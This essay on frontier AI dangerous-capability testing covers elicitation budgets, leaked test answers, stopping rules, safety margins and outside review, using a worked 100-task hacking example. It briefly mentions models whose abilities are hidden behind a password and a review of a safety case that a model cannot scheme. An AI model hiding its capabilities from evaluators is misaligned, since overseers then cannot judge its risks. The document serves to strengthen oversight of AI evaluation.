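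Standard 1.7 applies only to people who make a claim, but a developer makes one implicitly when it clears a model because its score is below a threshold. It is claiming that likely users couldn't push the score above the threshold, so it should document how far the score moves with more elicitation and with exposure to the test. The score can move without changing the decision. For example, if a model scores 10% and the threshold is 50%, a possible gain of 20 points would still leave it below the threshold.

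### An example near the threshold

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and has set its threshold at 50%. Solutions to 20 of the tasks are online, and the model solves 90% of those however much the testers spend. On the other 80, its score depends on the spending per task:

| Spending per task | 80 fresh tasks | 20 published tasks | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 26% | 90% | 38.8% |
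| $1,000 | 34% | 90% | 45.2% |
| $10,000 | 42% | 90% | 51.6% |
| $100,000 (projected) | 50% | 90% | 58.0% |

At $10,000 of spending, the raw score crosses the threshold but the score on fresh tasks doesn't. Each tenfold increase in spending has added 8 points to the fresh-task score, so if that continues, it will reach 50% at $100,000. A developer could honestly report any one of these results, and each would give a very different impression of the model.

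Comparing fresh and published tasks assumes the two sets are equally difficult. If the published tasks were easier, and the model would have solved 70% of them without a leak, its score on all 100 tasks at $10,000 would have been 47.6%. Testers can check the difficulty by running an older model, trained before the solutions appeared, on both sets.

The projection assumes that the trend continues. If the next tenfold increase added only 4 points, the model would score 46%. Testing this directly on the 80 fresh tasks would cost $8 million.

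The score would also vary somewhat by chance with a different set of 80 tasks. The 95% margin of error on the 42% is up to about 11 points either way, so the result is compatible with anything from about 31% to 53%.

### Seven practices that would help

| Practice | Error it corrects | Main cost | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie the budget to a named kind of attacker | The score describes no likely user | Testers as skilled as the attacker | Name a weak attacker |
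| Report scores at several budgets | One score conceals a rising trend | Compute for the largest budget | Leave out the budgets where scores rise |
| State the model's exposure to the test | Readers mistake memory for skill | Searching the training data | Search only for exact copies |
| Separate fresh and published tasks | Leaked answers raise the total | Writing new tasks | Make the fresh tasks harder |
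| Run a positive control | A broken procedure makes a model look weak | Building and testing control models | Pick controls that are easy to elicit |
| Fix a stopping rule in advance | Testers stop at a convenient score | Paying for runs that add little | Write the rule after a trial run |
| Add a safety margin | Users find better methods after release | Safeguards on some models that don't need them | Shrink the margin when a model reaches it |

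### Whose budget to use

Developers already describe types of attacker when they define their thresholds. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and its higher one concerns teams with, for example, millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Google's threshold for such weapons refers to attackers with low to medium resources. But developers don't say how much these attackers could spend on elicitation, and they don't test models at that level of spending.

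Besides an attacker's financial budget, the AI Security Institute considers their skill at elicitation and whether they know enough about the subject to write good prompts and judge the answers. A test by expert biologists may therefore overestimate what a novice could get from a model.

In the example, a developer that assumes an attacker with $1,000 per task can report a reassuring score of 34%. If it also has to report the score at $10,000, readers who expect a richer attacker can see the score of 42%. Publishing the choice of attacker before the test makes it harder to pick one that suits the result.

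### Exposure without publishing the training data

A useful statement of exposure would include the date of the newest training text, how the developer searched the training data for the test questions, and how many it found. It would also cover whether the model had trained on similar tasks and whether it could search the web during the test.

Companies are reluctant to describe their training data. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google declines to name its main sources of new human-written data, citing safety and security. But a developer can report that it found 3 of 100 tasks in its data without revealing where the rest of the data came from, though outsiders would still have to trust that it searched properly.

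Separate scores depend less on trust because anyone can check when a public solution appeared. But they don't show whether a model was trained on similar private tasks, and a developer may have bought thousands of these from a contractor. To measure how much that training helped, testers would have to give a comparison model the same training.

Separate scores also need enough fresh tasks. If only 20 of the 100 tasks were fresh, the margin of error would be up to 22 points either way, which is too wide to help with most decisions.

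### How many controls, and when to stop

A single positive control can show that the tools work, but estimating how often the procedure finds a real ability takes many more. To be 95% confident that it succeeds on at least 90% of capable models, testers would need to succeed on 29 out of 29 controls, or 14 out of 14 for at least 80%. Few teams have that many suitable models, and models with an ability hidden behind a password are often easy to unlock. An easier check is to give the team an older model and see whether they can match its best published score.

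Raising the budget only until the score levels off can fail badly when scores rise slowly. In the example, each doubling of spending adds about 2.4 points, or roughly two of the 80 tasks. A rule to stop when a doubling adds less than 3 points would end the test soon after $100, with a score below 30%, even though more spending would keep raising the score up to the threshold.

It is safer to spend the named attacker's whole budget and stop early only if the model clearly crosses the threshold on fresh tasks, since more elicitation won't change the decision after that. To prevent changes to the rule after a trial run, the developer could give an outside reviewer a dated copy.

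### How large the margin should be

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. One way to set a margin is to ask how much further an attacker's money will go by the time the developer can next act. If better methods make each dollar go k times as far, and each tenfold increase in spending adds g points, then

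alert score = threshold − g × log₁₀(k)

In the example, g is 8 and the threshold is 50%. Suppose the named attacker has $10,000 per task and methods improve enough to triple the value of a dollar each year, which is an invented rate:

| Time until the developer can act again | k | Alert score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 48.1% |
| 1 year | 3 | 46.2% |
| 3 years | 27 | 38.5% |

A developer could release this model, which has a fresh score of 42%, without extra safeguards if it keeps the model on its own servers and retests it every six months. That score is too high for a developer that publishes the weights, because it should plan for at least several years.

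The formula depends on guesses about future methods. When Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer, it said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right size confidently. This is a good argument against a precise margin, but it doesn't justify having none, because leaving out the margin is the same as setting k to 1 and assuming that nobody will find a better method.

Google allows itself to change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the capability threshold. This is reasonable after a false alarm, but a developer in a hurry could use it to remove the safety margin when it is needed. Publishing the old and new thresholds, with the reason for the change, would make such misuse harder.

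### Objections

Some tests are too dangerous to publish, and published questions soon leak into training data. But most of the practices require reporting only numbers: how many tasks there were, when they were written, how much the testers spent and how the model scored. Testers can give reviewers confidential access to prompts and scaffolds that would help attackers.

Developers and outside testers may also want to keep secrets from each other. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a double-blind evaluation in which a Gemini Flash Lite model was given confidential tests inside a cryptographic "box", so that the questions couldn't later be used to prepare models for them. Partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation. This method could also protect hazardous questions, but it would be harder to use for weeks of elicitation, when testers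 need to read failed attempts and fix their tools.

Cost is a more serious obstacle for small developers. In the example, running all 100 tasks at $10,000 each costs $1 million, though testers can use the same runs to estimate scores at lower budgets. A cheap first test can show which models need the expensive one. Testing less often can also help. Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, and said the shorter schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

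A score of 51.6% also looks more exact than it is, and a safety decision shouldn't depend on two tasks out of 100. Developers should therefore report a range, and treat a threshold inside that range as one they can't rule out. In the example, the range of 31% to 53% includes the threshold. With 320 fresh tasks and the same score, the range would shrink to about 37% to 47%, and the developer could conclude that the model was below the threshold for that attacker, before adding any margin. This rule gives developers a reason to run larger tests, which a rule based only on the central score doesn't.

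The most difficult objection is that experts should decide, because no fixed score can capture everything that matters. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which might miss new risks or lead to too much caution, and began to require an argument that its models were far enough from the thresholds. Judgement can also make a developer more careful, as when expert assessments contributed to OpenAI's caution over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in biology and cybersecurity.

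But experts can also clear a model on weak evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The seven practices leave room for judgement because they govern the evidence experts see. A developer can use the threshold as a default and let its experts depart from it. The experts should be free to add safeguards to a model that scores below the threshold, since tests miss some capabilities. To clear a model that scores above it, they should have to explain why in writing and let an outside reviewer respond.

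### What outside evaluators can check

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. A model's ability to help make weapons wouldn't trigger this requirement by itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

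Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost the whole report, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise Anthropic publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential information. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review that took about four person-months, so 30 days is tight. That review relied on a published argument, so a report alone can be worth checking. Anthropic's rules don't give reviewers a right to run the model.

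Some developers let outsiders test their models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes giving unnamed evaluators an early version for testing focused on catastrophic risks. If the final version was more capable, their results may understate its capabilities. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also includes independent external testing on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

Evaluators need different kinds of access to check different parts of a report:

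| Access | What evaluators can check |
|---|---|
| The full report | Whether the budget fits the named attacker and the conclusion follows from the scores |
| Records of the test runs | Whether the tools worked, and whether the model refused or looked up answers |
| The model without refusals | Whether a second team can get a higher score |
| A way to search the training data | Whether supposedly fresh tasks had leaked |

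A second team wouldn't have to repeat the whole test. In the example, the model solved about 34 of the 80 fresh tasks at $10,000 per task, so six more successes would bring it to the threshold. The team could retry only the roughly 46 failures with its own scaffold, for about $460,000. The model might solve some of those tasks on a second attempt by luck, so the team would also have to rerun the developer's scaffold on them and compare the results.
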